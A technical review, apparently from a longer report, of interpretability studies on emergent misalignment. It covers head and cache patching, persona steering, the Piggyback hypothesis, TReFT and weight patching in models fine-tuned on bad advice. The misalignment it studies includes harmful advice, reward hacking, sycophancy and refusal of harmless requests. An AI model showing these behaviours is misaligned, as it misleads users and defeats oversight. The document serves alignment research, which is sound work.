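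The three heads shared by all three models also seem to function similarly in each. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced these heads' activations in one fine-tuned model with those from another, the replacements reproduced 59% to 119% of the effect that the model's own heads had on its preference between two fixed answers. However, the fixed answers all came from the medical model, which may make the three models look more alike than they are.

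### Removing a direction and adding it back

A single direction in the residual stream would be a simpler explanation than a set of heads, if it worked. The 17-head study computed one at each layer by running both Qwen models on the same medical prompts and subtracting their average activations. It also tried a *crosscoder*, which is a version of the *sparse autoencoder*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites one model's activation vector as the sum of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary. A crosscoder learns a shared dictionary for two or more models, with a separate direction in each model for every feature.

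Both methods did far worse than the heads. Removing the direction gave 10 safe answers out of 36. The crosscoder found no feature that clearly belonged to the fine-tuned model alone, and the closest candidate responded to the tokens of the chat template. The author thinks the behaviour is spread over many weak contributors, so a method succeeds to the extent that it can combine them. However, the comparison favours the heads, because the greedy search chose them for their effect on medical answers, while the average difference and the crosscoder's dictionary were not built with that aim.

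A second test compared removal with injection on 15 questions. For the injection, the author added the direction to the original model at layer 15, scaled to half the typical size of the activations there. At this scale, its effect differed most from that of a random direction of equal size.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original model, direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
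| Original model, random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned model, direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

This injection produced the misleading margin mentioned earlier. It lowered the safe margin from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while injecting a random direction lowered it only to 19.9. But nine of the 15 written answers were still safe, and the real direction produced only one more unsafe answer than the random one. Removing the direction was also less effective than the margins suggested. It raised the safe margin far more than removing a random direction did, but five answers were still unsafe.

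The successful removal used 17 heads and the failed injection used one direction, so the two results are not a like-for-like test of the author's claim that the behaviour is easy to remove and hard to install. Whether the 17 heads are sufficient for the behaviour remains an open question until someone copies them from the fine-tuned model into the original. The author lists that test among the results that would change their mind.

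### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had reported a single direction that could either induce or suppress misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice, and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their average activity had risen. They then *steered* the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment.

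The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. OpenAI says in its summary that the suppression was almost complete for the model trained on insecure code but not for one trained on bad legal information. It also says that steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them short.

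These results came from judged answers, so they don't share the weakness of the logit margins. However, the subtraction can suppress a behaviour that the feature didn't cause, because steering by a fixed amount can push an activation well past its value in the original model. Replacing the activation returns it to that value. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the most effective way to reduce misalignment was to steer with a different feature, one for the assistant persona, whose activity had dropped the most in misaligned models. This brought the misalignment score below 1%, which fits the idea that removing misalignment largely means restoring something the original model already did.

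The choice of model is unlikely to fully explain why OpenAI could install misalignment with one direction when the medical study could not. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* describes a partial replication on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the same two models the medical study used. It reports that similar features, including ones for villains and gaslighting, mediate emergent misalignment in both.

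The author of the medical study suspects the training method. The fine-tuning added a small adapter to frozen weights, so the safe behaviour was still there and had merely been outvoted. Removing the bad behaviour only requires tipping the vote back, while installing it means building something new, and the author found nothing compact to build it from. The first half of this is plausible. The second overlooks the adapter itself, which is compact and does install the behaviour. A rank-1 adapter adds

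$$\Delta W x = s\,b\,(a^\top x)$$

to the output of the layer it modifies. The direction $b$ is always the same, but the amount depends on the input $x$. Steering adds the same amount to every token of every question. A fixed vector could therefore fail to reproduce a change that is just as simple but varies with the input.

The two studies also differed in how they searched and what they looked for. Wang and colleagues tried 1,000 features and kept those that were best at causing misalignment. The medical study tested one kind of direction, chosen without regard to whether it could install the behaviour. OpenAI's graders were looking for malicious or unethical answers. A model trained on a great deal of fiction probably already has a feature for villains, which steering can amplify. Giving believable but wrong medical advice may require a different error for each question.

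*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) provides evidence against attributing the whole difference to the kind of behaviour. Like OpenAI's work, it studies a persona direction and broad misalignment, but in Qwen2.5 models. Removing a model's own direction roughly halved a misalignment rate of 21%. Transplanting the direction into another model that shared only its pretraining with the source had a small but real effect, producing misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% for random directions. So removal can work better than installation even for a persona. No experiment has yet varied the model, the training and the search one at a time. The search looks like the most promising one to vary first, because the steering methods differ so much and it is the easiest to change.

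### A plausible mechanism that fails the patching test

The idea that fine-tuning adjusts circuits a model already has predates the work on emergent misalignment. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing circuits. In one of them, from 2024, researchers copied attention-head outputs from fine-tuned models into a base model. According to Loos and Eberle, this showed that fine-tuning can improve an existing circuit for tracking entities in a text. Prakash and colleagues used the finding to develop a training method that locates the components that favour correct reasoning and updates only those, in some cases 1.59% of the total. The method raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by up to 11.4%.

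A structure that existed before fine-tuning and looks sharper afterward isn't necessarily responsible for the improvement. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested one such structure in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to answer questions like "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. The original model answers 36.3% correctly, and an adapter trained on the easier questions raises this to 71.9%.

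Llama represents the numbers in these questions partly with *Fourier planes*. Each plane is spanned by two directions, and the numbers lie on a circle in it. A number $v$ sits at $(\cos(2\pi v/T), \sin(2\pi v/T))$, where $T$ is the circle's period, so with $T = 10$ the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position. Fine-tuning made the circles for periods such as 2, 5 and 10 cleaner and left most others unchanged. The natural hypothesis was that the cleaner circles had improved the answers.

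Todd and colleagues tested this by patching only the coordinates in eight of these planes, which represent the starting month and the offset, from a fine-tuned model into the original. Accuracy went from 36.3% to 37.3%, no better than patching a random subspace of the same size. They then ignored the hypothesis and looked for the directions in which the two models' activations differed most, at layer 18 and the last token of the question. With $P$ as the projection onto those directions, the patched activation is

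$$h_{\text{patched}} = P\,h_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{original}}.$$

Patching 16 directions raised accuracy to 65.5%. Todd and colleagues also tested a second adapter, which was trained only to make the circles cleaner, with no feedback on its answers. The model with this adapter reached 73.3% by itself, and patching 16 directions from it gave 68.9%. Patching 16 random directions had almost no effect.

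The paper describes this as recovering about 91–94% of fine-tuned performance. That figure is the patched model's accuracy divided by the fine-tuned model's. The original model already gets 36.3% right, so a patch that did nothing would recover about half by this measure. The patch closes 82% of the gap between the original and fine-tuned models for the first adapter and 88% for the second. These are still large effects for 16 directions out of several thousand, though they may be slightly overstated because the directions came from the same prompts used to measure accuracy.

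A further test helps to explain why the first patch failed. When the researchers replaced each question's values along the 16 directions with the average for all questions with the same sum (starting month plus offset), accuracy stayed at about 60%. When they averaged over questions with the same offset instead, accuracy fell to 38.5% for one adapter and 22.2% for the other. The 16 directions therefore mostly carry the sum, whereas the planes held the two numbers to be added. The model may already have done the addition by layer 18, in which case cleaning up the two numbers there would come too late. Training an adapter to clean up the circles worked very well, and doing the same with random planes made the model worse, so the circles do matter, but they didn't carry the improvement at layer 18.

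Copying values along a small set of directions into the original model also installed most of the new behaviour. Unlike a steering vector, the patch supplied different values for each question. Even patching a single direction this way closed half the gap for the first adapter.

### Features that spread with reinforcement learning

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, studied a beneficial kind of spread. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, using either supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to imitate a stronger model's full solutions, or reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers. The reinforcement-learning models kept or improved most of their abilities in other subjects. For example, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score on SciQ, a science test, from 78.5% to 89.5%, while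 supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 51.8%.

To compare the models' insides, Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders and measured how strongly each feature belonged to the tuned model. If $d_{\text{orig}}$ and $d_{\text{tuned}}$ are a feature's directions in the two models, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert d_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_{\text{orig}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}.$$

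A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5, and a feature found only in the tuned model scores 1. Most features scored close to 0.5 under both kinds of training, but supervised fine-tuning created many features that scored above 0.8, while reinforcement learning created few. The crosscoder in the medical study found no such features after supervised fine-tuning, but that study trained only a tiny adapter, whereas Shi and colleagues changed every weight.

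They then looked for the features behind the spread. For each of five tests outside mathematics, they took the questions that the reinforcement-learning model got right and the original got wrong, and listed the features that were much more active in the tuned model. Fifty features appeared on all five lists for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the tuned models fail 14% to 46% of those questions. Setting them to a high value made the original models answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly. The effects also appeared on two tests they had not used to choose the features.

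These figures are hard to interpret because of how the questions were chosen. The tuned model starts with every selected question right and the original with every one wrong, so any disturbance can only lower the tuned model's score and raise the original's. On multiple-choice questions, even a disturbance that reduced the original model to guessing would seem to improve it. PIQA, one of the two additional tests, offers two options per question, so guessing would fix about half of the original model's errors. Amplifying the features fixed 28% and 33%. Shi and colleagues report no control with random features. Running one, and scoring both models on all the questions, would show whether these features carry the improvement from mathematics to other subjects.

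## Finding the token positions that carry the behaviour

The experiments with attention heads showed which parts of the network carry a behaviour, but not at which tokens. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, replaced head outputs at every token position. Misalignment could already be present in the model's activations when it finishes processing the system prompt, or it could arise only as the model writes its answer. Researchers distinguish these possibilities by replacing activations at only some positions.

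### Replacing keys and values at chosen positions

In symbols, the weighted sum of values that an attention head computes at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $q_t$ is the head's query at position $t$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are its key and value at position $j$, and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. To test a set of positions, a researcher replaces $k_j$ and $v_j$ at those positions, in every layer, with the other model's keys and values. The receiving model still computes everything else with its own weights.

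Replacing the keys and values at every layer cuts off whatever fine-tuning changed at those positions, because later tokens get information about earlier ones only through keys and values. This requires the receiving model to also recompute the tokens that follow. Replacing the residual stream at a single layer is a weaker intervention, because the keys and values in earlier layers stay as they were, and the receiving model's own weights compute the ones in later layers from the replaced vector.

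As with heads, copying the fine-tuned model's prompt cache into the original model tests whether the cache is enough to produce the behaviour, and copying the original model's cache into the fine-tuned one tests whether the fine-tuned model needs its own cache to produce it.

Prefix tokens can't attend to the user's query, so their keys and values are the same for every question. Because postfix tokens can attend to it, the original model's postfix cache may encode that model's interpretation of the question, including that it calls for a careful answer. Copying that cache could repair the answer for this reason alone. Taking the postfix cache from a prompt with an empty query avoids this problem, but the patched model then loses any information about the question that its own postfix cache held.

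### The Piggyback Hypothesis

Fine-tuning rewards a model for producing the training answer, but doesn't specify which part of the prompt should trigger it. A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to associate bad advice with questions about money, or with the prefix, which is identical in every training example and also comes before every test question. Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), propose that emergent misalignment spreads because the behaviour attaches to tokens that all prompts share, which then carry it to unrelated subjects. The paper shares several authors with *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, so this report calls the two papers the "Piggyback study" and the "Persona Hierarchy study".

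The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on wrong financial advice and kept each model's default system prompt in training and testing. GPT-5 scored the answers to general questions for alignment, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, they changed the text of the prompt by replacing ten random tokens in the prefix, the query or the postfix. They swapped each token for one of its five nearest neighbours among the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent its vocabulary. They repeated this ten times per prompt. The table gives average alignment scores.

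| Part of the prompt changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 40.8 |
| Prefix | 73.2 | 65.5 |
| Query | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Postfix | 44.2 | 49.5 |
| Query, rephrased by GPT-5 | 36.7 | 41.4 |

In one example, the user writes "hey I feel bored" and the fine-tuned Llama suggests investing in cryptocurrency. After small changes to the prefix, such as a wrong year and a capitalised "USER", it suggests online games. Replacing the query with random tokens did not help, and Llama's average score was still only 34.2.

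The printed answers to those random queries recommend penny stocks and cryptocurrency. When asked about gender roles, a fine-tuned model likewise recommended industries to invest in. So at least some of the misalignment in these models is bad financial advice given in answer to unrelated questions. An alignment score doesn't separate this advice from the hostility to humans that Betley and colleagues observed, and different token positions might carry the two behaviours.

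Changing the text is also a crude test. The postfix in these templates has only about five tokens, so the researchers could change fewer tokens there than in the prefix. A garbled prefix may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to what fine-tuning stored in it. Cache replacement avoids both problems because it leaves the text unchanged.

Replacing the keys and values of the prefix with the original model's raised Llama's alignment score on general questions from 40.8 to 90.4 and Qwen's from 39.7 to 86.5. Patching the same number of query positions produced smaller and less consistent gains. Replacing the residual stream at the prefix, one layer at a time, worked best at layer 10 for Llama, which raised the score to 78.7, and at layer 9 for Qwen, which raised it to 65.6. The best single layer thus achieved about three quarters of the gain from replacing the keys and values in Llama, and a little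 over half in Qwen.

The result held in several variations. Patching the prefix raised the score to about 90 whether the training set had 50 examples or 5,000, and for a model trained on bad advice from four subjects instead of one. In models trained for one to six epochs (passes through the data), patching reduced the share of misaligned answers from 41–57% to zero. These percentages are all multiples of 1/44, which suggests only 44 answers per model, so the true rate after patching could still be a few per cent. Patching also worked in models trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, raising the score from 49.1 to 80.6 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 53.1 to 89.6 for Qwen2.5-3B.

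The patch sometimes removed the trained behaviour as well as its spread. On financial questions, the subject of the training data, it raised Llama's alignment score from 22.8 to 70.0. In a harmless example, Llama was trained on factual questions with answers of a word or two and became terse everywhere. It answered a user who was fed up with their husband with "Divorce." Patching the prefix raised the average length of its general answers from 17 words to 253 but left its factual answers at about two words. In that model, the prefix carried the terse style to other subjects but wasn't necessary for short factual answers.

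### When the prefix is not the carrier

The prefix patch did not work on Qwen3-8B. This model has no default system prompt, so its usual prefix is only the marker that opens the user's turn. Adding Qwen2.5's system prompt during both fine-tuning and testing, then patching it, didn't help either. Replacing the postfix cache with one computed from an empty query did restore alignment. The researchers suggest that Qwen3's developers may have trained it with varied system prompts, which would make a fixed prefix less useful as a shortcut, but the training details are not public.

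In Qwen2.5, patching either the prefix or the postfix greatly improved the general answers. Misalignment may need both parts, or the postfix may carry information that fine-tuning stored in the prefix to the answer, so that patching either one blocks the transfer. Patching the postfix had little effect on Llama, whose answer tokens may attend to the prefix directly.

Which tokens carry the behaviour also depends on what the prefix contains during fine-tuning. When the researchers removed all tokens before the query, both Llama and Qwen2.5 still became misaligned, and patching the postfix raised Llama's score from 44.0 to 80.1 and Qwen2.5's from 51.9 to 88.5. When they trained under the system prompt "You are a harmful assistant", patching the prefix raised Llama's score only from 27.6 to 42.6, probably because the donor had processed the same instruction and its cache also pushed the model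 towards harm.

Llama barely learned to give bad advice when only the system prompt was removed. It scored 74.5 on financial questions after fine-tuning, so its score of 87.1 on general questions isn't strong evidence that misalignment needs a system prompt to spread. The researchers don't explain why Llama became misaligned with no prefix but not with the short one.

### TReFT

If fine-tuning attaches a behaviour to the prefix, preventing the prefix representations from changing should limit the spread. The Piggyback study tests this with *token-regularised fine-tuning* (TReFT). It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss $L_{\text{SFT}}$:

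$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{N|P|} \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \sum_{t \in P} \left( \frac{\lVert k_t^{\ell} - \bar{k}_t^{\ell} \rVert^2}{\lVert \bar{k}_t^{\ell} \rVert^2} + \frac{\lVert v_t^{\ell} - \bar{v}_t^{\ell} \rVert^2}{\lVert \bar{v}_t^{\ell} \rVert^2} \right).$$

$P$ is the set of prefix positions, $N$ is the number of layers, $\bar{k}$ and $\bar{v}$ are the original model's keys and values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the size of the original vectors makes a 10% change add the same penalty in every layer. Because the prefix comes before the query, $\bar{k}$ and $\bar{v}$ are the same for every training example.

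The main alternative is *data interleaving*, which mixes good answers from other subjects into the training data. The other methods tested are KL penalties, which keep the model's output probabilities close to the original model's, and a version of TReFT that protects the query instead of the prefix. The table shows alignment scores for Llama-3.1-8B trained on bad legal advice. A successful method would score high on general questions and low on legal ones, since the aim is to teach the bad advice without it spreading to other subjects.

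| Method | General questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5 | 13.3 |
| Data interleaving | 64.1 | 15.3 |
| KL penalty on examples from other subjects | 68.8 | 20.3 |
| TReFT on the prefix | 85.6 | 27.7 |
| TReFT on the query | 91.0 | 79.0 |

Protecting the query stopped the model from learning much, while protecting the prefix left most of the legal misbehaviour in place and removed most of the spread. This is good evidence for the hypothesis because it shows that the model can learn the behaviour without changing its prefix much. Zhao and colleagues report that TReFT reduced emergent misalignment 33.5% more than data interleaving did, but that figure compares the final alignment scores, 85.6 for TReFT and 64.1 for data interleaving. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, TReFT raised the score by 38.1 points and data interleaving by 16.6, though TReFT also taught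 the legal behaviour less thoroughly.

Results elsewhere were more mixed. Across four models and four subjects, the researchers combined the two scores into one that rewards both learning and containment. On the project page, *The Piggyback Hypothesis*, they claim that TReFT wins or ties every comparison, but in their table, data interleaving scores 83.9 and TReFT 83.0 for Qwen2.5-32B trained on health. In some comparisons, TReFT used half the learning rate or half the epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, which may reduce spread by itself. The legal comparison for Llama used the same settings for both methods.

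TReFT reduced the spread of harmless behaviours too, but often left much of it. A model trained to refuse financial questions also refused 91% of questions on other topics, and with TReFT it still refused 47%. The method also requires knowing which positions to protect. For Qwen3-8B, applying it to the postfix raised general alignment from about 47 to between 67 and 73. Llama scored 80 to 86 with the prefix protected.

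### Twelve behaviours, patched in both directions

The Piggyback study copied caches only from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Loos and Eberle patched in both directions and compared a wider range of behaviours. They trained LoRA adapters for 12 tasks on each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B.

Four tasks teach *conventions*: replying in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks only for a final number. Four teach *dispositions*: three use bad medical, financial or sports advice and test for broad misalignment, and the fourth trains the model to agree with users' claims about geography and tests whether it endorses false claims in other fields. The last four teach *capabilities*: extracting JSON records in a house style, parsing sentences into trees with 117 kinds of intent, and transcribing Georgian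 and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

Loos and Eberle used three levels of coverage. At the lowest, they replaced the cache for every prompt token except the last. That token gets its own level because it is where the model computes the first word of the answer. The second level covers the whole prompt, and the third also covers the answer, with both models running side by side and the donor's keys and values replacing the receiving model's after each new token. Combining the results from the two directions gives four categories:

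| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model does not rely on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache is enough for the original model** | German, lowercase, refusal, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen models), misalignment, sycophancy | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
| **Cache is not enough** | Misalignment on the Qwen models, when the patch leaves out the last prompt token | JSON extraction, sentence parsing, both transcription tasks |

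Conventions and dispositions mostly transferred with the cache, while capabilities mostly depended on the fine-tuned weights. The transcription tasks were a partial exception, since they transferred in part. The categories are approximate, and lowercase writing on Qwen2.5, for example, reached only about 48% in the original model. The single case in the upper right cell is weak evidence about fine-tuning because the original Llama already reasoned step by step fairly often.

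The misalignment entries depend on small numbers. With its cache replaced throughout by the medical model's, the original Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the medical model and none without patching. Most of the behaviour transferred, but these rates are much lower than those in the Piggyback study. Loos and Eberle counted only answers that a judge rated at least 4 out of 5 for "evil", a standard that much bad investment advice would not meet.

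The division between tasks makes sense if the prompt cache mainly selects which of the model's existing abilities it uses. The original model can already write German, and would do so if a system prompt asked. But it hasn't learned the key names in an invented JSON house style, which appear only in the fine-tuning data. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning for conventions and dispositions may act like a learned steering signal written into the prompt representations. This describes what ordinary fine-tuning stores in the cache, not the limit of what a cache can hold. They cite work in which researchers matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks by training the cached keys and values directly.

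The same question matters to engineers because sharing one cache among several fine-tuned models saves computation. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, ran adapters for question answering and arithmetic over the cache of the original Qwen3-1.7B. The adapters lost only a few points, which Loos and Eberle count as evidence that capabilities depend little on the cache. Rajput concludes more cautiously that the experiments do not establish equal quality. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) reports that an updated version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash still gave many correct retrieval answers from its predecessor's cache, but that full responses changed in content and where they stopped. Retrieval is a capability, while deciding where to stop is closer to a convention, so these results broadly agree with the division.

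### A few template tokens

Loos and Eberle then extended the patch one token at a time and measured closeness to the fine-tuned model on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier. On Qwen2.5, closeness rose early for German, lowercase, step-by-step reasoning and two of the three misalignment datasets, with jumps at some of the template tokens and around the name "Qwen" in the system prompt. The user's question added little. Closeness jumped again at the template tokens after the question, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for dispositions. This explains why leaving out the last prompt token weakened misalignment so much.

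Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these experiments, and almost the entire shift came from the nine tokens after the user's question, which are the same in every conversation. When the patch from the fine-tuned to the original model stopped at the end of the question, closeness for conventions and dispositions was only 0.02 to 0.17. The important positions in Qwen2.5 also hold tokens that were identical in all training examples, as the Piggyback Hypothesis predicts.

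A jump at the last template token doesn't show that this token is sufficient alone, because the sweep has also replaced all the earlier positions. The behaviour may also have started elsewhere. The last token attends to everything before it, so if it holds information that fine-tuning first placed in the system prompt, replacing it will still cause a jump.

Closeness is also only an approximate guide to behaviour. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports transplanting keys and values between two personas in Llama-3.1-8B. Making the representations resemble those of the target persona did not reliably make the text express that persona. This matters less for Loos and Eberle's main categories, because those categories come from written answers.

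### Higher learning rates and full fine-tuning

Most of these results come from LoRA with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Loos and Eberle varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mainly for the German task on Qwen2.5. At every rate they tried for one full epoch of LoRA, the fine-tuned cache made the original model reply in German 78% to 97% of the time. When the fine-tuned model wrote from the original model's cache, it used no German at learning rates up to $10^{-5}$, but used it in 64% of answers at $10^{-4}$ and 86% at $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Training at higher rates apparently enabled the weights to produce German without the fine-tuned cache, although that cache was still sufficient to make the original model do so.

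Full fine-tuning followed the same curve at learning rates about eight times lower. At $10^{-5}$, about 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers stayed German when it used the original model's cache. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 97% did, and the fine-tuned model's cache had lost most of its effect, making the original model answer in German only 21% of the time. With enough training, a behaviour can therefore go from depending on the cache to hardly using it. Updating every entry of only the matrices that LoRA normally adapts gave similar results, so the difference from LoRA comes from the unrestricted rank of the update, not from the additional parameters that full fine-tuning trains.

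Misalignment behaved differently from German. In full fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 and Llama at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, swapping in the original model's prompt cache reduced misaligned answers from 5–8% to at most 2%, so the fine-tuned models still relied on their own cache. But putting the fine-tuned model's cache into the original model produced at most 1% misaligned answers. The misalignment apparently needed both the altered cache and the altered weights. This fits the Piggyback study's success in repairing fully fine-tuned models, and it means that a successful repair doesn't show that the cache alone held the behaviour.

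### Narrow behaviours and the prefix

The Persona Hierarchy study seems to point the other way. The researchers ran Qwen3-4B models from the grids described earlier, each under its training prompt. These models had been trained on goblin mentions or reward hacking (code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). The researchers replaced each fine-tuned model's residual stream with the original model's, one layer at a time, at either the prefix or the postfix positions.

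Patching had the largest effects in the middle layers, roughly 11 to 19 of 36. In the reward-hacking model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", whose behaviour spread widely, patching the postfix at layer 16 lowered the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%. In goblin models with narrow spread, patching the prefix removed much of the habit and patching the postfix did little. The goblin model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt showed the opposite pattern. Most reward-hacking models depended more on the postfix, but those with narrower spread depended more on the prefix.

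For both behaviours, the prefix had a larger effect and the postfix a smaller one when the behaviour was narrower. The researchers connect this to their theory that training under a prompt close to the model's default persona changes something all prompts share. On that interpretation, the postfix carries the shared persona and the prefix carries prompt-specific personas.

A narrow behaviour depends on the prefix, as expected, because the system prompt distinguishes the contexts where the behaviour appears from those where it doesn't. In the patching experiment, restoring the original prefix representations weakened the behaviour. This shows that the behaviour depends partly on how training changed those representations, and not only on how it changed later tokens' responses to them. But the experiment tested models only under their training prompts, so it didn't directly show which positions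 carry a behaviour in a new context.

### Do the two findings conflict?

In the Piggyback study, the prefix carries a behaviour that spreads broadly. In the Persona Hierarchy study, dependence on the prefix goes with narrow spread. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the word "broad". The Piggyback study put the training prefix before every test question and varied the subject. The Persona Hierarchy study kept the kind of task the same and varied the prefix. If a behaviour appears wherever its carrier does, the expected results are:

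| Carrier | New subject, training prefix | Familiar subject, new prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix used in training | Behaviour appears | Behaviour disappears |
| Postfix | Behaviour appears | Behaviour appears |

A behaviour carried by the prefix would therefore look broad in one study and narrow in the other. The differences in design are established, but the single mechanism used to explain this table is an inference, because neither study patched the same model under both kinds of test.

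Some evidence supports the inference, since Llama's misalignment depended on the prefix and hardly at all on the postfix, and garbling the prefix text raised its alignment score. The inference is harder to square with the Persona Hierarchy study's financial-advice experiment with a random code string, described earlier, in which Llama's misalignment was only about 11 percentage points lower under other prompts. If the code string had carried the behaviour, the drop should have been much larger. But the researchers added their system prompts after a date header that Llama's template always includes, so part of the prefix stayed the same in every test. The header or the postfix could have carried the misalignment, but the researchers did not patch positions in that model.

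The choice of model may also explain part of the difference. The Persona Hierarchy study patched positions in Qwen3-4B, and the Piggyback study found that the closely related Qwen3-8B carried misalignment in its postfix even with a fixed system prompt. Qwen3 models may tend to carry behaviour in the postfix, but that can't explain the whole difference, because the narrow goblin models depended on the prefix within Qwen3-4B. The studies also used different behaviours and interventions. The type of patch is unlikely to be the main reason, though, because the Piggyback study's single-layer patches also worked on the prefix.

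Researchers could test the inference on a single fine-tuned Llama model. They would ask it about new subjects under the training prefix, then about the training subject under a completely different prefix, with the date header changed as well. If the prefix carries the behaviour, the behaviour should persist with new subjects and largely disappear with the new prefix. If it persists in both cases, patching the postfix under the new prefix would show whether the postfix also carries the behaviour.

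## Swapping weights between the original and fine-tuned models

To find which weight changes started a behaviour, researchers swap weights between the original and fine-tuned models and check whether the behaviour appears or disappears. Copying activations shows only where the behaviour passes through the network.

### An important activation in an unchanged component

Suppose that component A feeds component B, and that B's output decides whether the model misbehaves. In the original model, A writes 0. Fine-tuning changes A's weights so that it writes 2. B triples its input in both models, because fine-tuning left its weights alone. B's output is therefore 0 in the original model and 6 in the fine-tuned one. A researcher can try to restore the 6 by copying one thing at a time into the original model:

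| Copied from the fine-tuned model | A writes | B writes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| B's activation | 0 | 6 |
| A's activation | 2 | 6 |
| B's weights | 0 | 0 |
| A's weights | 2 | 6 |

Copying either component's activation restores the full output, so activation patching can't distinguish A from B. Swapping weights can, because B's weights are the same in both models and swapping them changes nothing, while swapping A's weights transfers the whole behaviour.

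Real models show a similar mismatch. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a sibling specialised for mathematics. It ranks the model's channels (single coordinates of its activation vectors) in two ways, by how much their activations differ between the two models and by how much the attached weights differ. The top 1% of one ranking shared only 3.8% to 5.6% of its channels with the top 1% of the other. Two random lists of that size would share about 1%, so the rankings are only weakly related.

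A large weight change is not necessarily an important one. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train selected subsets of a LoRA adapter's weights. Training random subsets moved the weights about as far as training the others, but hardly changed the model's predictions. To find out what a weight change does, researchers have to swap the changed weights between the models and measure the result.

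### Weight Patching

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, used this kind of swap to search a whole model. They copied weights from instruction-tuned Llama models into the pretrained versions, one component at a time, and ran the same input before and after each swap.

The first step is to decide which weights belong to a component. Each MLP neuron in these models has three weight vectors: a gate $g$, an up-projection $u$ and a down-projection $d$. For an input $x$, the neuron adds

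$$\text{SiLU}(x \cdot g)\,(x \cdot u)\,d$$

to the residual stream, where SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs. Swapping a neuron means swapping all three vectors. For an attention head, Sun and colleagues swap the query and output matrices but leave out the key and value matrices. Many current models share keys and values among several heads, so swapping those matrices would alter more than one head.

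That choice keeps the swaps clean, but single-head swaps would miss any changes fine-tuning made to the matrices that compute keys and values. This is a limitation because, in the cache experiments, keys and values at prompt tokens carried many fine-tuned behaviours.

The second step is to score each swap. Generating and grading answers for every neuron would take too long, so Sun and colleagues use an internal measure they call an *anchor*. They run the fine-tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, and average the difference in the residual stream at one fixed position. This gives a direction for each layer. They steer the original model with each direction in turn and keep the one that best restores the instructed behaviour, $v$. The anchor measure for a model $M$ on input $x$ is the similarity between $v$ and the residual stream $z$ at the same layer and position:

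$$F(M, x) = \text{sim}\big(z(M, x),\, v\big).$$

The restoration score of component $c$ is again a share of the gap restored, this time measured on the anchor and averaged over inputs:

$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{orig}}^{c \leftarrow \text{ft}}, x) - F(M_{\text{orig}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{ft}}, x) - F(M_{\text{orig}}, x)}\right].$$

Here $M_{\text{orig}}^{c \leftarrow \text{ft}}$ is the original model with only the weights of $c$ taken from the fine-tuned one.

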